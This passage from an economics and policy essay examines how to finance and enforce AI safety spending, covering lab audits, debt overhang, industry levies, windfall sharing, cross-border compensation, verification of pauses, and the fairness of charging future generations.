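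- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The companies agreed on dates in December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each will form its team and hire its auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

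The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing event but didn't sign. The four layers don't include a safety fund or payments between companies.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. Audits could still make labs devote more of their computing power to safety. If every lab raised that share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would offset part of this reduction by racing harder, putting the other 75% of their computing power into capability research and leaving none for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

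The accord could still make a contract between labs easier to write. The signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, and outside auditors will already be inside each company. But those auditors will be there to check safety controls, so somebody would have to ask them to also check who leads and who owes what. Competition law could be another obstacle. Gan notes that even the meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and a contract in which rivals share profits would probably raise more.

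### When old debts block new safety spending

A lab that already owes a lot may refuse to pay for safety even if it is certain to lead. The economist Stewart Myers described this problem, now called debt overhang, in 1977.

Suppose a lab will be worth 150, but there is a 20% chance of an accident that makes it worthless. A safety measure that costs its shareholders 12 would prevent the accident. On average the measure is worth 20% of 150, or 30. But the creditors would also lose their money in an accident, so part of the 30 benefits them.

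| Debt the lab already has | Shareholders' gain | Creditors' gain | Do the shareholders pay 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | Yes |
| 60 | 18 | 12 | Yes |
| 90 | 12 | 18 | They break even |
| 120 | 6 | 24 | No |

With a debt of 120, shareholders would spend 12 to gain 6. A new loan wouldn't help, because they would have to repay it out of the same gain. The creditors could pay for the measure themselves and still be 12 better off. A single bank could easily arrange this, but thousands of bondholders would find it much harder because each would prefer the others to pay.

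The leading labs don't seem close to this point. In the example, debt becomes a problem at 60% of what the lab would be worth without an accident, or $840 billion for a company worth $1.4 trillion. Even the $27 billion Meta bond that Halperin mentioned is tiny by comparison.

The labs can also raise money without borrowing. Basu reports that OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion from private investors, about 2% of its valuation. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. At the rate of safety spending that AI Frontiers estimates, $30 billion would last decades. If a lab of this size underinvests in safety, it is probably because it wants the money for something else.

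Selling shares also puts pressure on a developer. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

Debt overhang could appear quickly if valuations fell. Long-term commitments to buy computing power work much like debt, because a lab owes the money whether or not it wins. If a lab fell behind, most of the benefit of its further safety spending could go to its suppliers and creditors. That lab would also be the most tempted to take risks to catch up.

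### A levy or a share of the windfall

An industry levy replaces the contract with a law. If each of the three labs has to pay 4 when the loan falls due, the lender gets its 12. Each lab still expects to gain 6, but two of them pay for a benefit that goes to a rival, and one of those two may be bankrupt by then. A levy on revenue is safer because the leader pays more of it. If the leader has 60% of the industry's revenue and the others have 20% each, the leader pays 7.2 and the others pay 2.4 each.

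The levy also covers labs that didn't exist when the government borrowed the money, and companies that chose not to sign a voluntary agreement. This makes it the best of the remedies for repaying a lender. It would do little about the race, since 7.2 is small next to a prize of 300.

The Windfall Clause, which researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, could raise enough to repay the lender. A company that signs it promises to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. In the example, a clause that took 40% of the leader's gain would raise the 12 that the lender needs, as long as every lab had signed and the lender was paid first.

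Gan tested a smaller prize, although not as a model of the Windfall Clause. If the prize is worth 100 instead of 300, racing labs cut their research share from 50% to 8.4%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. A clause that gave away two thirds of the prize should have a similar effect. The formula for the hurdle implies that labs would slow down even more if they divided that 200 equally among themselves instead, because the losing labs would then have more at stake in a catastrophe.

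Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, also recommends sharing the prize, but for a somewhat different reason. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy a very powerful AI, and the loser gets almost nothing. Each player expects the other to deploy if it waits, and a catastrophe would hurt both players whoever caused it. A player therefore faces the same harm from catastrophe whether it deploys or waits, so the risk doesn't make either player wait, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Giving the loser a large enough share of the prize removes the reason to hurry.

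Tan's result depends on the rival being certain to deploy and just as likely to cause a catastrophe. In Gan's model, by contrast, a lab that slows down lowers the total risk, so fear of catastrophe still holds it back a little. Gan's model seems more realistic for three or four labs that differ in how careful they are.

It would be hard to get labs to sign a clause that gives away two thirds of the profit, because they would be giving up much of what their investors are paying for. They could easily accept giving away a tiny part of an unlikely profit, but that would hardly slow anyone down. Lenders would also be reluctant to rely on money that arrives only if profits become extraordinary.

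### Premiums after an accident, as with nuclear plants

US law requires nuclear plant operators to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site with a large reactor. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must afterwards pay an extra premium of up to roughly $166 million per reactor, regardless of who caused the accident. The US has more than 90 reactors, so these premiums can add up to about $15 billion.

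A similar pool for AI labs would be much weaker. With only three labs, each would have to cover a third of the damage, and an accident bad enough to need the pool might ruin all their businesses at once. The pool also pays out after damage, while the lender in the example needs money after a success. The labs could reverse the scheme so that each paid 4 once one of them had profited, but that would be a flat levy collected later.

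Equal premiums don't give a lab much reason to be careful either. If it causes an accident, it pays a third of the bill and its rivals pay the rest. Charging riskier labs more would help, and inspections by the other members of the pool might too. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, partly because an accident at one plant could damage the whole industry.

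Tan proposes making the lab that causes the harm pay for it. In the two-player model, this removes the incentive to deploy too early if the liability is twice one player's loss from a catastrophe, since the catastrophe hurts both. Tan acknowledges that nobody could collect after an existential disaster, but argues that the threat of liability would still deter labs beforehand. That is doubtful for the worst risks, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, and a catastrophe would wipe those out anyway.

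### Owning shares in each other

Labs could also share the gain by owning parts of one another. If each of the three labs owns a third of every lab, each receives 10 whoever leads. But a lab that alone pays for the safety measure still gives up 12 to gain 10, so the labs would have to split the cost as well, at 4 each.

Cross-shareholdings between labs would do more to slow the race than to help repay the loan. A lab that owned a third of each competitor would gain nothing by taking the prize from them. By Gan's formulas, it would also weigh the full danger from its own research against its share of the benefit, and would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. This is another inference, since Gan doesn't study shared ownership.

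Small stakes in rival labs wouldn't slow the race between them. Google was an early investor in Anthropic, and the two companies still compete. Equal stakes might slow the race, but they would also give the labs a reason to stop competing on price. Customers could then pay more, and competition authorities would probably object to that.

### Publishing safety research, or all research

If a lab publishes its safety research, other labs don't have to repeat it, which is why the example counts the cost of 10 only once. But publishing doesn't raise money. A lab that pays for research and gives it away still has only a one-in-three chance of gaining the 30, so it needs the contract or a levy just as much.

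Better safety research can also lead labs to move faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the risk from 75% to 63% if labs keep the same speed. But racing labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, which brings the risk back up to 66% and cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

Publishing capability research has a much larger effect in Gan's model. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and the reward for speed would disappear. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each lab would take into account all the danger its research caused. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to.

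Gan presents this as an ideal case. A delay of a few months before publication would bring back part of the race, and so would research that labs kept secret. Lenders might also object to full publication, because a lab that publishes all its discoveries may earn too little to repay them. Published findings would also reach foreign labs, which could use them to race ahead without signing any agreement.

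## What breaks if a different state gains?

A government can tax AI labs in its own country but not those abroad. If it borrows to pay for safety and the new industries grow in another country, its taxpayers have to repay the loan without the extra income. The other country could promise to contribute, but no court could enforce that promise.

### Is there a deal to make?

In this illustration, country A makes a sacrifice for safety and country B has an AI boom. Whether B has a reason to compensate A depends on how A's sacrifice is connected to B's boom.

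If the boom would have happened anyway, B gets only a lower risk of catastrophe from A's spending. Suppose A spends 10 on safety research, and the lower risk is worth 6 to each country. A loses 4 and B gains 6, so if B pays A between 4 and 6, both end up better off than if A had spent nothing.

If the lower risk were worth 15 to A, A would pay for the research alone, and B would have little reason to contribute. The United States could easily be in A's position, because a very small fall in Americans' risk of death would justify a $100 billion programme, even if every new AI company were Chinese. But in that case, the US government would have to repay the loan from ordinary taxes.

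B has much more to share if A's research makes the boom possible, perhaps because businesses won't use the new AI until it is safe. With another 20 of output, B gains 26 and could pay A any amount from 4 to 26.

The hardest case is a slowdown in which state B takes over state A's customers, because much of B's gain then comes from A. Suppose A loses 30 units of output, B picks up 20 of them, and the lower risk is worth 8 to each. A's net loss is 22 and B's net gain is 28, so B can fully compensate A and still gain. If the lower risk is worth only 3 to each, A's net loss is 27 and B's net gain is 23, so B can't fully compensate A without losing overall.

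| What happens | A's result | B's result | Payment that would suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays for safety, and B's boom would have come anyway | −4 | +6 | 4 to 6 |
| A's research makes B's boom possible | −4 | +26 | 4 to 26 |
| A slows down, and the lower risk is worth 8 to each | −22 | +28 | 22 to 28 |
| A slows down, and the lower risk is worth 3 to each | −27 | +23 | None |

A slowdown might not lower the risk. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country with a rival that is six months behind and keeps racing. If both race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader stops for 12 months and works only on safety, it falls to 29%. But if the leader slows down only when the monthly danger reaches a ceiling, it rises to 97%, because most of that slowdown comes late, when AI is already very capable, and lets a less careful rival catch up.

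These figures make the generous assumption that the danger ends for both countries as soon as one of them develops AI that outperforms top experts. Some of the results depend heavily on this assumption.

### A bargain among 18 regions

Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues (2021) calculate what an international climate bargain could look like in *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?* They extend their earlier single-region model to 18 regions, each with 80 living cohorts of selfish adults. In the model, capital moves freely between regions, so they all face the same interest rate. Economies are most productive at an average temperature of 11.6°C, so warming helps Russia and Canada but hurts India. In the high-damage scenario, which the figures below use, India eventually loses 43.9% of its GDP if nobody acts.

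The policy is a worldwide carbon tax combined with payments that depend on where and when people are born. An international body such as the International Monetary Fund would issue green bonds to compensate the losers and later tax the winners to repay the bonds.

| | Carbon tax alone | Equal gain for everyone | Payments capped at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting tax per ton of CO2 | $111.70 | $87.50 | $91.40 |
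| Worst result for any cohort | 18.0% loss | 4.3% gain | 4.0% gain |
| Best result for any cohort | 47.6% gain | 4.3% gain | 35.6% gain |
| Largest payment, as a share of lifetime consumption | None | 39.9% | 10% |
| Long-run interest rate | 2.9% | 4.2% | 4.0% |

Payments between countries can't achieve this without debt, because people born around the start of the policy have no gains to share, so the money has to come from later generations. But with AI, B's present taxpayers could compensate A's directly if the benefits arrive within 15 years.

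The equal-gain policy gives the most compensation to people now alive or born soon in Russia, former Soviet Central Asia and Eastern Europe, where industry uses a lot of fossil fuel. They receive around 15% of their lifetime consumption. Indians born after 2200 pay about 40% of theirs. In the long run, people in several other hot regions, including Brazil and Sub-Saharan Africa, pay roughly 30%, and people in the US and China pay almost 15%. Giving the whole gain to future generations barely helps the Indians born after 2200, who still pay 38.2%.

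Capping everyone's payment at 10% works far better. It lowers the guaranteed gain only from 4.3% to 4.0%, and some future Indians end up 35.6% better off. This is probably because the largest payments are so far in the future. At 4% interest, $1,000 paid in 2200 is worth only about $1 today, so current generations lose little by giving it up.

A cap on payments for AI safety would be more expensive for country A, which made the sacrifice. At a 4% discount rate, each dollar cut from a payment country B owes in ten years would still cost A about two thirds of a dollar today.

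### What happens without China

The 4.3% gain also requires every region to join. If every region except China introduces the carbon tax, the participants gain about 60% less. If China joins after 20 years, the gain is 3.8%, compared with 2.8% if every region waits until 2040.

Smaller groups can gain even less. An alliance of China, the US, Western Europe, Britain, Japan, South Korea, and Hong Kong could make its members only 0.9% better off, and China acting alone could gain 0.3%. Kotlikoff and colleagues found no other group that could make its members better off.

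The main obstacle is that a carbon tax in some countries makes fossil fuel cheaper in the others. If every region except China charged $100 a ton, China's total emissions would rise by 78%. Similarly, if AI labs in one country slow down, they may leave more chips for labs elsewhere.

An AI agreement would need fewer members, because only a few countries have the chips and researchers to build the most advanced systems. But each member would matter more. If the US and China agreed to pause and one of them kept building these systems, the agreement might have almost no effect.

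Kotlikoff and colleagues think the equal-gain policy is extremely unlikely to succeed, even if everyone agreed to it. Future Indians would accept it if they could sign today, but young Indians in 2120 would already have the cooler climate and no incentive to keep paying for it.

### Why would a state repay?

Governments that borrow abroad often repay, even though lenders can rarely take them to court. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) argue in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* that a government that defaults may lose access to future loans. A farming country might borrow after a bad harvest and repay after a good one, because it will need to borrow again after the next bad harvest. Lenders can safely lend to it until the money saved by defaulting equals the value of being able to borrow again.

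A higher interest rate can't replace this threat. A government that doesn't intend to repay won't care how much interest it owes.

The threat doesn't always work. At the end of 1935, during the Great Depression, 77% of Latin American dollar loans held by Americans were in default. *Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) argues that a good reputation alone can't support lending to small countries. Rogoff also doubts that AI will pay off the West's debts.

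Suppose the farming country owes 104 after a good harvest. It can repay and borrow 100 after the next bad one, or it can default, put the 104 in a Swiss bank at 4%, and withdraw 108 when the harvest fails. If it defaults, it has more money than the new loan would have provided and owes nothing. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that lenders need direct sanctions, such as the power to disrupt the country's trade.

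The disagreement is largely about whether a country that defaults can save safely abroad. Eaton and Gersovitz thought creditors might seize its foreign accounts, which would leave it with assets such as gold that earn no interest. In late 1979, banks impounded Iranian balances. Iran reportedly also had trouble paying for ordinary trade after the banks declared its government in default.

Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, accept that reputation among lenders isn't enough to support debt if the defaulter can save abroad. But a country that breaks its word to lenders may also lose the trust of employers, trading partners or allies. If those relationships bring large and lasting benefits, the fear of losing them can support a lot of debt without formal sanctions. They also cite an assessment that the historical evidence for direct sanctions is weak.

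### The richest debtor may have the least to fear

None of this research is about AI, so applying it to AI is an inference. In all three explanations, a state repays because it still needs something from other countries, such as loans, trade or a safe place for its savings. A state that AI made extremely rich might need these things much less.

Suppose B owes A $1 trillion in ten years. If B's boom disappoints, B will have a strong reason to repay because it will want to borrow again, but it will have little money. If the boom is enormous, B can easily pay but may never need another loan, so the threat of being denied future loans is weakest in that case.

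Eaton and Gersovitz make a similar point about ordinary growth. A fast-growing country wants to borrow before it becomes rich, but may not expect to need lenders again by the time repayment is due. They conclude that such a country may have less incentive to repay.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that without a way to force compliance, states would keep an AI agreement mainly because breaking it would damage their reputation. Finke thinks reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trade with states that lack it, but is uncertain whether they will.

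The inference is much weaker for a moderate boom, since rich countries borrow all the time. A state whose economy grew by 4% a year instead of 2% would still want to sell bonds and buy foreign goods. It would have to become far more self-sufficient than any economy today before it could ignore everyone else.

### Getting paid before the boom

The simplest remedy is for B to pay A before the gain arrives. B could raise the money by selling bonds to its own citizens. It would then owe the money to people who vote in its elections. Repayment would still depend on B's growth, but A's taxpayers would no longer bear the risk that B refuses to pay.

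A could take the money and keep racing. If B owes 25 for a slowdown, it could limit this risk by paying 2.5 each quarter for ten quarters and stopping as soon as A breaks the agreement. B then risks only one payment at a time. A risks more, because customers who move to B may not come back if B stops paying.

B also has to believe beforehand that the boom will happen. If it sees only a one-in-four chance of gaining 28, it won't pay 25 in advance. Both countries would then have to rely on a promise of payment that depends on whether the boom happens.

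B could make that promise by giving A bonds that A can sell. Banks and pension funds in B might buy many of them, so a default would hurt B's own economy. A would get cash straight away, though less if buyers expected B to default.

### Collateral, shares and chips

B could also hand over collateral, which A would keep if B didn't pay. This isn't much help for most developing countries because, according to *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, the foreign assets that creditors could seize are trivial compared with what those countries owe. A richer state could deposit foreign bonds worth 25 with a neutral bank, keep earning interest on them, and get them back if the boom never came. Data centres inside B would be useless as collateral because A couldn't seize them.

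If countries A and B held shares in each other's AI industries, the payment would adjust automatically, and nobody would have to work out how much of one country's success came from the other's restraint. Suppose each owns 10% of the other's industry, and both industries are worth 500. If B's industry grows to 2,000 while A's shrinks to 200, A's stake in B's industry rises from 50 to 200.

But B could seize the shares or tax away the dividends. In this example, B would gain 200 by taking A's stake and lose only 20 if A retaliated in kind. The threat of retaliation protects the shares well only while the two industries are of similar size. Eaton and Gersovitz believe that fear of seizure and default is a major reason so little capital reaches poor countries.

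If A or its allies controlled the supply of advanced chips, they could threaten to cut B off. This is a direct sanction of the sort that Bulow and Rogoff consider necessary, and it could be powerful while B was still building data centres. The threat would weaken once B had enough chips or could make its own, and advanced AI might help B do that.

Chip controls also do little to hold back a rival in Gan's model. The rival needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity extends this to 13.3 months, while halving the rate at which the leader's discoveries reach the rival extends it to 14.9 months. Better security at the leader's labs may therefore be worth more than chip controls.

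Finke mentions a stronger form of control, in which members of an agreement hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any of them could halt AI development by withholding its key. This would give A a way to respond to a default, but shutting down another country's AI industry over an unpaid debt could cause a far worse conflict. Finke hopes for such infrastructure but doesn't assume it will exist.

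Broome and Foley propose a less drastic threat for their World Climate Bank. Countries would have to belong to it before they could belong to the World Trade Organization, the IMF or the World Bank. Leaving the climate bank would then put a country's trade at risk as well as its credit.

An AI fund could copy this rule. Losing access to IMF loans would hardly matter to a state that no longer needed to borrow, but losing its place in world trade might. The other members would also have to be willing to expel B. If B sold the best AI services, many members would probably rather forgive its debt.

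### What the two sides have to check

If a payment rewards a slowdown, both countries must be able to verify that the slowdown is real. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed US–Chinese agreement, for example, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited facilities. The countries would stop advancing AI from 2035 to 2040.

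Gan asks how long such a pause could last. Each country can keep to it or secretly resume development. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both race again.

With these values, cheating isn't worthwhile if inspectors have at least a 32% chance of detecting it within the time the trailing country would need to catch up. That time shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing, even though neither country's AI improves. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, and monitoring becomes more expensive.

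| Months into the pause | Months the trailing country needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain from pausing rather than racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth, and the agreement no longer holds. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If each country needs two months to restart after an alarm, the limit falls to 10.9 months. All of these limits are far short of Plan A's five years.

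Inspectors could also check safety research. If both countries commit to the leader's level of safety work, cooperation becomes more valuable and the pause can last 25.5 months.

A loan to pay for inspectors wouldn't extend the pause, because the countries give up when monitoring costs more than it is worth to them, even if they still have cash. Compensation might extend it. If the leader would win 55% of the strategic control at stake in a race, instead of half, the follower finds cheating more tempting and the limit on the pause falls from 18.9 months to 10.8. By a rough calculation from Gan's formulas, the leader could restore the original limit by paying the follower 0.2, about an eighth of what the leader gains from the pause. The payment would have to be conditional on the follower keeping to the agreement.

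The exact dates mean little because Gan chose the values of pausing, racing and cheating for illustration. In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a decisive loss, although the original leader still finishes first in Gan's simulation. With the catastrophe risks from Gan's scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that nobody would believe a threat to restart one.

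The broader result, that growing computing power makes a pause harder to police, is more convincing. It also holds when Gan assumes the two countries are more alike, and the time limits become tighter. A rival six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At the assumed cost of monitoring, those two countries couldn't begin a pause.

### Leaving the agreement

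A country can also leave openly. Finke considers an agreement between NATO members and China to limit the computing power used to train an AI model. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw earlier with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre so far.

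The conditions for relaxing the limit need to be both accurate and easy to verify, which is difficult. It is easy to verify that five years have passed, but that is weak evidence that AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is a better guide, though experts may disagree about how much is enough. A long period without AI accidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one on purpose.

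Compensation would make these disputes worse. If B pays A for every month of a slowdown, A has a reason to say AI is still too dangerous and B has a reason to say it is safe, so neither should make the final decision about when payments stop.

Earlier treaties offer creditors little reassurance, because states have withdrawn from them or tried to. The US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It also withdrew from the Paris climate agreement, rejoined, and then began to withdraw again. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still don't recognise its departure.

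If B's debt to A were only a clause in an AI treaty, B might claim that leaving the treaty also cancelled the debt. A separate contract could make clear that B would still owe it. Even if nobody left early, A would need that contract, because most of the growth meant to repay A would come after the limits ended, when the treaty might have expired.

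## Is it fair to send part of the bill to those who gain later?

A loan can leave the people who repay it better off and still treat them unfairly. Broome and Foley acknowledge this about the World Climate Bank they propose. They argue that people who emit greenhouse gas harm others unjustly, that the injustice remains even if the victims pay them to stop, and that emitters have no right to that money. Broome and Foley would pay emitters anyway because, after years of failed climate talks, they believe governments won't accept a sacrifice.

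Whether an AI safety loan is fair depends heavily on what it pays for and who repays it. It could pay for research, or it could pay AI labs to slow down. The people who repay it might be rich shareholders or unemployed programmers.

### Paying a ransom

In the 2022 version of their proposal, Broome and Foley write that nobody needs to bear the burden of mitigating climate change. They compare the arrangement to paying a ransom. The kidnapper doesn't deserve the money, but the victim's family may still be glad to have the option of paying. If later people would rather pay than live with severe climate change, refusing the deal because it is unjust to them would leave them worse off.

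The comparison has a weak point, because a kidnapped person's family decides whether to pay, whereas with climate bonds the people causing the harm decide how much the victims will pay. The victims can't refuse because most of them haven't been born.

*No Justice in Climate Policy?* (Bernstein 2016) examines the moral argument behind the climate bank proposal. Broome separates duties of justice, such as the duty not to harm a particular person, from the general duty to make the world better. He thinks emitting greenhouse gas violates both, but that making people more virtuous could not control climate change. Bernstein replies that moral persuasion may be worth including even if it is insufficient by itself, and that its failure doesn't entitle anyone to ignore justice when designing the bank. He thinks a suitably developed climate bank might satisfy the demands of justice.

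A loan for AI safety research is hardly a ransom, since the money goes to researchers who haven't threatened anyone. Paying labs to slow down is much closer to one. Suppose a government offers $1 billion for each percentage point by which a lab lowers its risk of causing a catastrophe. A careful lab lowers its risk from 2% to 1% and gets $1 billion. A careless lab lowers its risk from 10% to 4% and gets $6 billion, although it is still four times as likely as the careful lab to cause a catastrophe. Other labs might then put off safety work until someone pays them to do it.

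The government could avoid this by requiring every lab to reach a minimum standard at its own expense, and paying only for improvements beyond it. In a 2022 response to Broome and Foley, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius makes a similar point about fossil fuel companies. Governments may have to buy off some powerful opponents, but they can also threaten them with nationalisation or hostile laws, which lowers the price. Reforms also don't need unanimous support. Countries introduced universal suffrage without first making sure that nobody had an interest in opposing it.

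AI labs have a weaker claim to compensation than coal companies in one respect. A coal company loses its main asset if climate policy succeeds, while an AI lab still has an AI business after making its models safer. A lab that slows down alone could lose its lead, but its rivals would then gain, and charging them would be fairer than charging later taxpayers.

### Better off than what?

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, thinks Broome and Foley's approach encourages extortion. In *The threat of intergenerational extortion* (2017), he warns against joining, or buying off, an "intergenerational climate Mafia". People alive now have power over later people, who can't do anything to them in return. If everyone accepts that current generations may charge future ones for not harming them, Gardiner sees little to stop current generations from charging as much as they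 can.

Requiring a Pareto improvement gives later people very little protection, because their situation is compared with the disaster they would otherwise face. Gardiner imagines a generation that hands on 3.7°C of warming and a huge debt. Its descendants might still prefer this to the collapse of agriculture, so the deal would count as a Pareto improvement. In Kotlikoff and colleagues' climate model, even people taxed half their lifetime consumption count as winners.

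The same problem could be even worse with AI, because the value of avoiding death is so large. If the $100 billion safety programme is worth $10,000 to each American, as in the most optimistic of the earlier estimates, repaying the ten-year loan costs each only about $435. But a government could charge each person $9,000, collect about $3 trillion, and still claim everybody had gained. A fair charge therefore has to be based on what the programme cost and who should bear that cost.

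Gardiner's objection that one generation is extorting another applies less well to AI than to climate change. Older people can demand a high price for climate policy because the worst damage will come after they die. An AI catastrophe might come within a few years and kill them too, so they have a strong reason to prevent it. It is more worrying that AI companies could extort everybody else.

Gardiner also doubts that the promised gains would arrive. A generation could borrow for climate policy and spend the money on itself, or pay for projects that would have gone ahead anyway, as has happened with carbon offsets. A government could similarly borrow for AI safety and spend the money making its own AI more powerful. Some research makes AI both safer and more powerful, so the misuse would be hard to prove.

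Later people could still fairly pay part of the cost. Gardiner distinguishes making them contribute from making them absorb the whole cost, and objects to the second. Gardiner would prefer a Climate Justice World Bank that shared costs according to principles of justice, even if this meant a sacrifice for people alive now. But Broome and Foley proposed their bank because they think governments will refuse any such sacrifice. Gardiner's version is fairer, but it needs cooperation that climate negotiators have so far failed to get.

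### How many people will there be?

The promise that nobody loses also depends on who will exist. Economists usually define a Pareto improvement for a fixed group of people, but climate policy changes which people are born and how many. Broome and Foley therefore count a change as an improvement if it makes some existing people better off and none worse off, and leaves later people resources at least as good as before.

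Arrhenius points out that "at least as good" could mean several things. Suppose one policy leaves 1,000 units of resources to 100 people, and another leaves 1,000 units to 400 people. The total is equal, but each person has 10 units under the first policy and 2.5 under the second. If 2.5 units aren't enough for a decent life, it would be strange to say the second policy involved no sacrifice. Measuring resources per person avoids this problem, but it doesn't count the extra lives as a benefit. Choosing between the measures requires a moral judgment, which Broome and Foley had hoped to avoid.

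This question matters little for a ten-year AI safety loan, because most of the people who repay it are already alive, but it matters much more if the government keeps refinancing the loan. Someone born in 2050 wouldn't exist if AI had caused human extinction in 2030. It is unclear whether existing is a benefit that a person can owe money for, and a bill based on that idea would have no obvious upper limit.

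### Sharing the cost of a war

Matthew Rendall, who writes about public debt and future generations, is much more comfortable with charging later generations. A generation may have a duty to act against a threat without having a duty to pay the whole cost. Rendall thinks debt is least controversial when several generations benefit. The standard example is a major, justified war. The people who fight it have risked their lives, so it seems reasonable for their children to help pay for the ammunition. Borrowing may also make people more willing to fight.

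Rendall makes a similar case for research into clean technology, which states could pay for partly or even entirely with debt. Later people would be better off sharing the cost than inheriting the results of too little research, done too late. The argument fits AI safety research fairly well, because that research could also protect people for a long time.

But in the standard example, war, a foreign enemy causes the danger, whereas the danger from AI comes partly from companies that the borrowing government could regulate. If a government let its own companies create a risk and then borrowed to reduce it, later taxpayers could reasonably ask why it hadn't made the companies pay. The war comparison works better for a country that faces danger from foreign AI labs it has no power over.

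Corvino argues that how much of the cost today's people may pass on depends on how the government chose the carbon price. One method sets the price equal to the damage from an extra ton of CO2, with future damage discounted partly because later people will probably be richer. Suppose a ton causes $200 of damage, or $50 after discounting. People today then make only the cuts that cost up to $50 a ton, and later people live with the rest of the damage. Corvino thinks it would be unfair to charge later people for those cuts as well, because their expected wealth was already used to justify leaving them with more of the damage.

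The other method sets whatever price is needed to meet a target, such as the Paris Agreement's limit on warming. If that price is $150, Corvino thinks people today must pay the first $50 themselves but may pass on almost all of the remaining $100.

Corvino explains this with a tennis club where each pair has the court for an hour and must spend the last ten minutes smoothing it for the next pair. The first three pairs skip this, so the court needs an extra thirty minutes of repairs when the fourth pair arrives. The fourth pair must still do its own ten minutes, but it can fairly ask later pairs to give up some of their time to share the repairs.

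The argument against double charging is not entirely convincing. Corvino compares double charging to making rich people pay more for public health care and then giving them worse treatment. But many governments tax rich people more and also exclude them from some benefits, and many voters think this is fair. Whether double charging goes too far depends on the total burden.

The tennis example fits AI less well than climate change, because earlier generations didn't leave behind a dangerous stock of AI. People today are creating the danger themselves. They could still separate the safety spending that is worthwhile for their own benefit from any extra spending for later generations. In Jones's simulations, giving weight to one future generation more than doubles the average optimal spending, and that increase is the part later people could most fairly repay.

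### Three principles for dividing the bill

Philosophers who write about climate costs often use three principles. The polluter-pays principle charges people according to how much of the problem they caused, the beneficiary-pays principle according to how much they gained, and the ability-to-pay principle according to how much they can afford.

Each principle gives strange results when used alone. If one lab causes slightly more danger than another but has a hundredth of its money, it seems wrong to charge the poorer lab more. If two equally rich labs cause the same danger but only one profits from it, the one that profits should probably pay more. And if two labs have the same money and profits, the more dangerous one should pay more.

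| Group | Did they cause the risk? | Will they gain from AI? | Can they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Yes, more than anyone else | Probably, though some will lose the race | The most successful ones can |
| Current taxpayers | Partly, as voters, customers and investors | Many will | It varies |
| Future taxpayers | Only those who are adults now | On average, but very unevenly | If the growth arrives |
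| Displaced workers | Barely more than other citizens | They may lose more than they gain | Often not |
| Countries without frontier labs | Hardly, unless they supply chips or money | They may get cheaper services but lose industries | Rich ones can |

With climate change, the principles often assign the bill to different people. The past emitters who caused much of the problem are dead, while later generations are expected to be rich but did nothing wrong. With AI, all three principles assign the bill first to the developers, because the companies creating the risk also expect much of the gain. This is a good reason to repay a safety loan with a levy on AI companies, as long as the levy charges successful companies more than failing ones.

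Current taxpayers have some responsibility too. They elect the governments that decide what labs may do, and many use AI or own shares in AI companies through their pensions. But their influence is small and unequal. An office worker whose employer requires them to use AI has less influence than an early investor in a lab.

Broome and Foley expect later generations to be richer on average, unless climate change becomes extreme. AI may also make people richer on average, but an average is a poor guide to who should repay the debt. Suppose two people each earn $150,000 today. Ten years later, one has lost a programming job to AI and earns $60,000, while the other owns AI shares and has an income of $400,000. Their average income has risen to $230,000, so in a model based only on that average, both could easily afford to repay.

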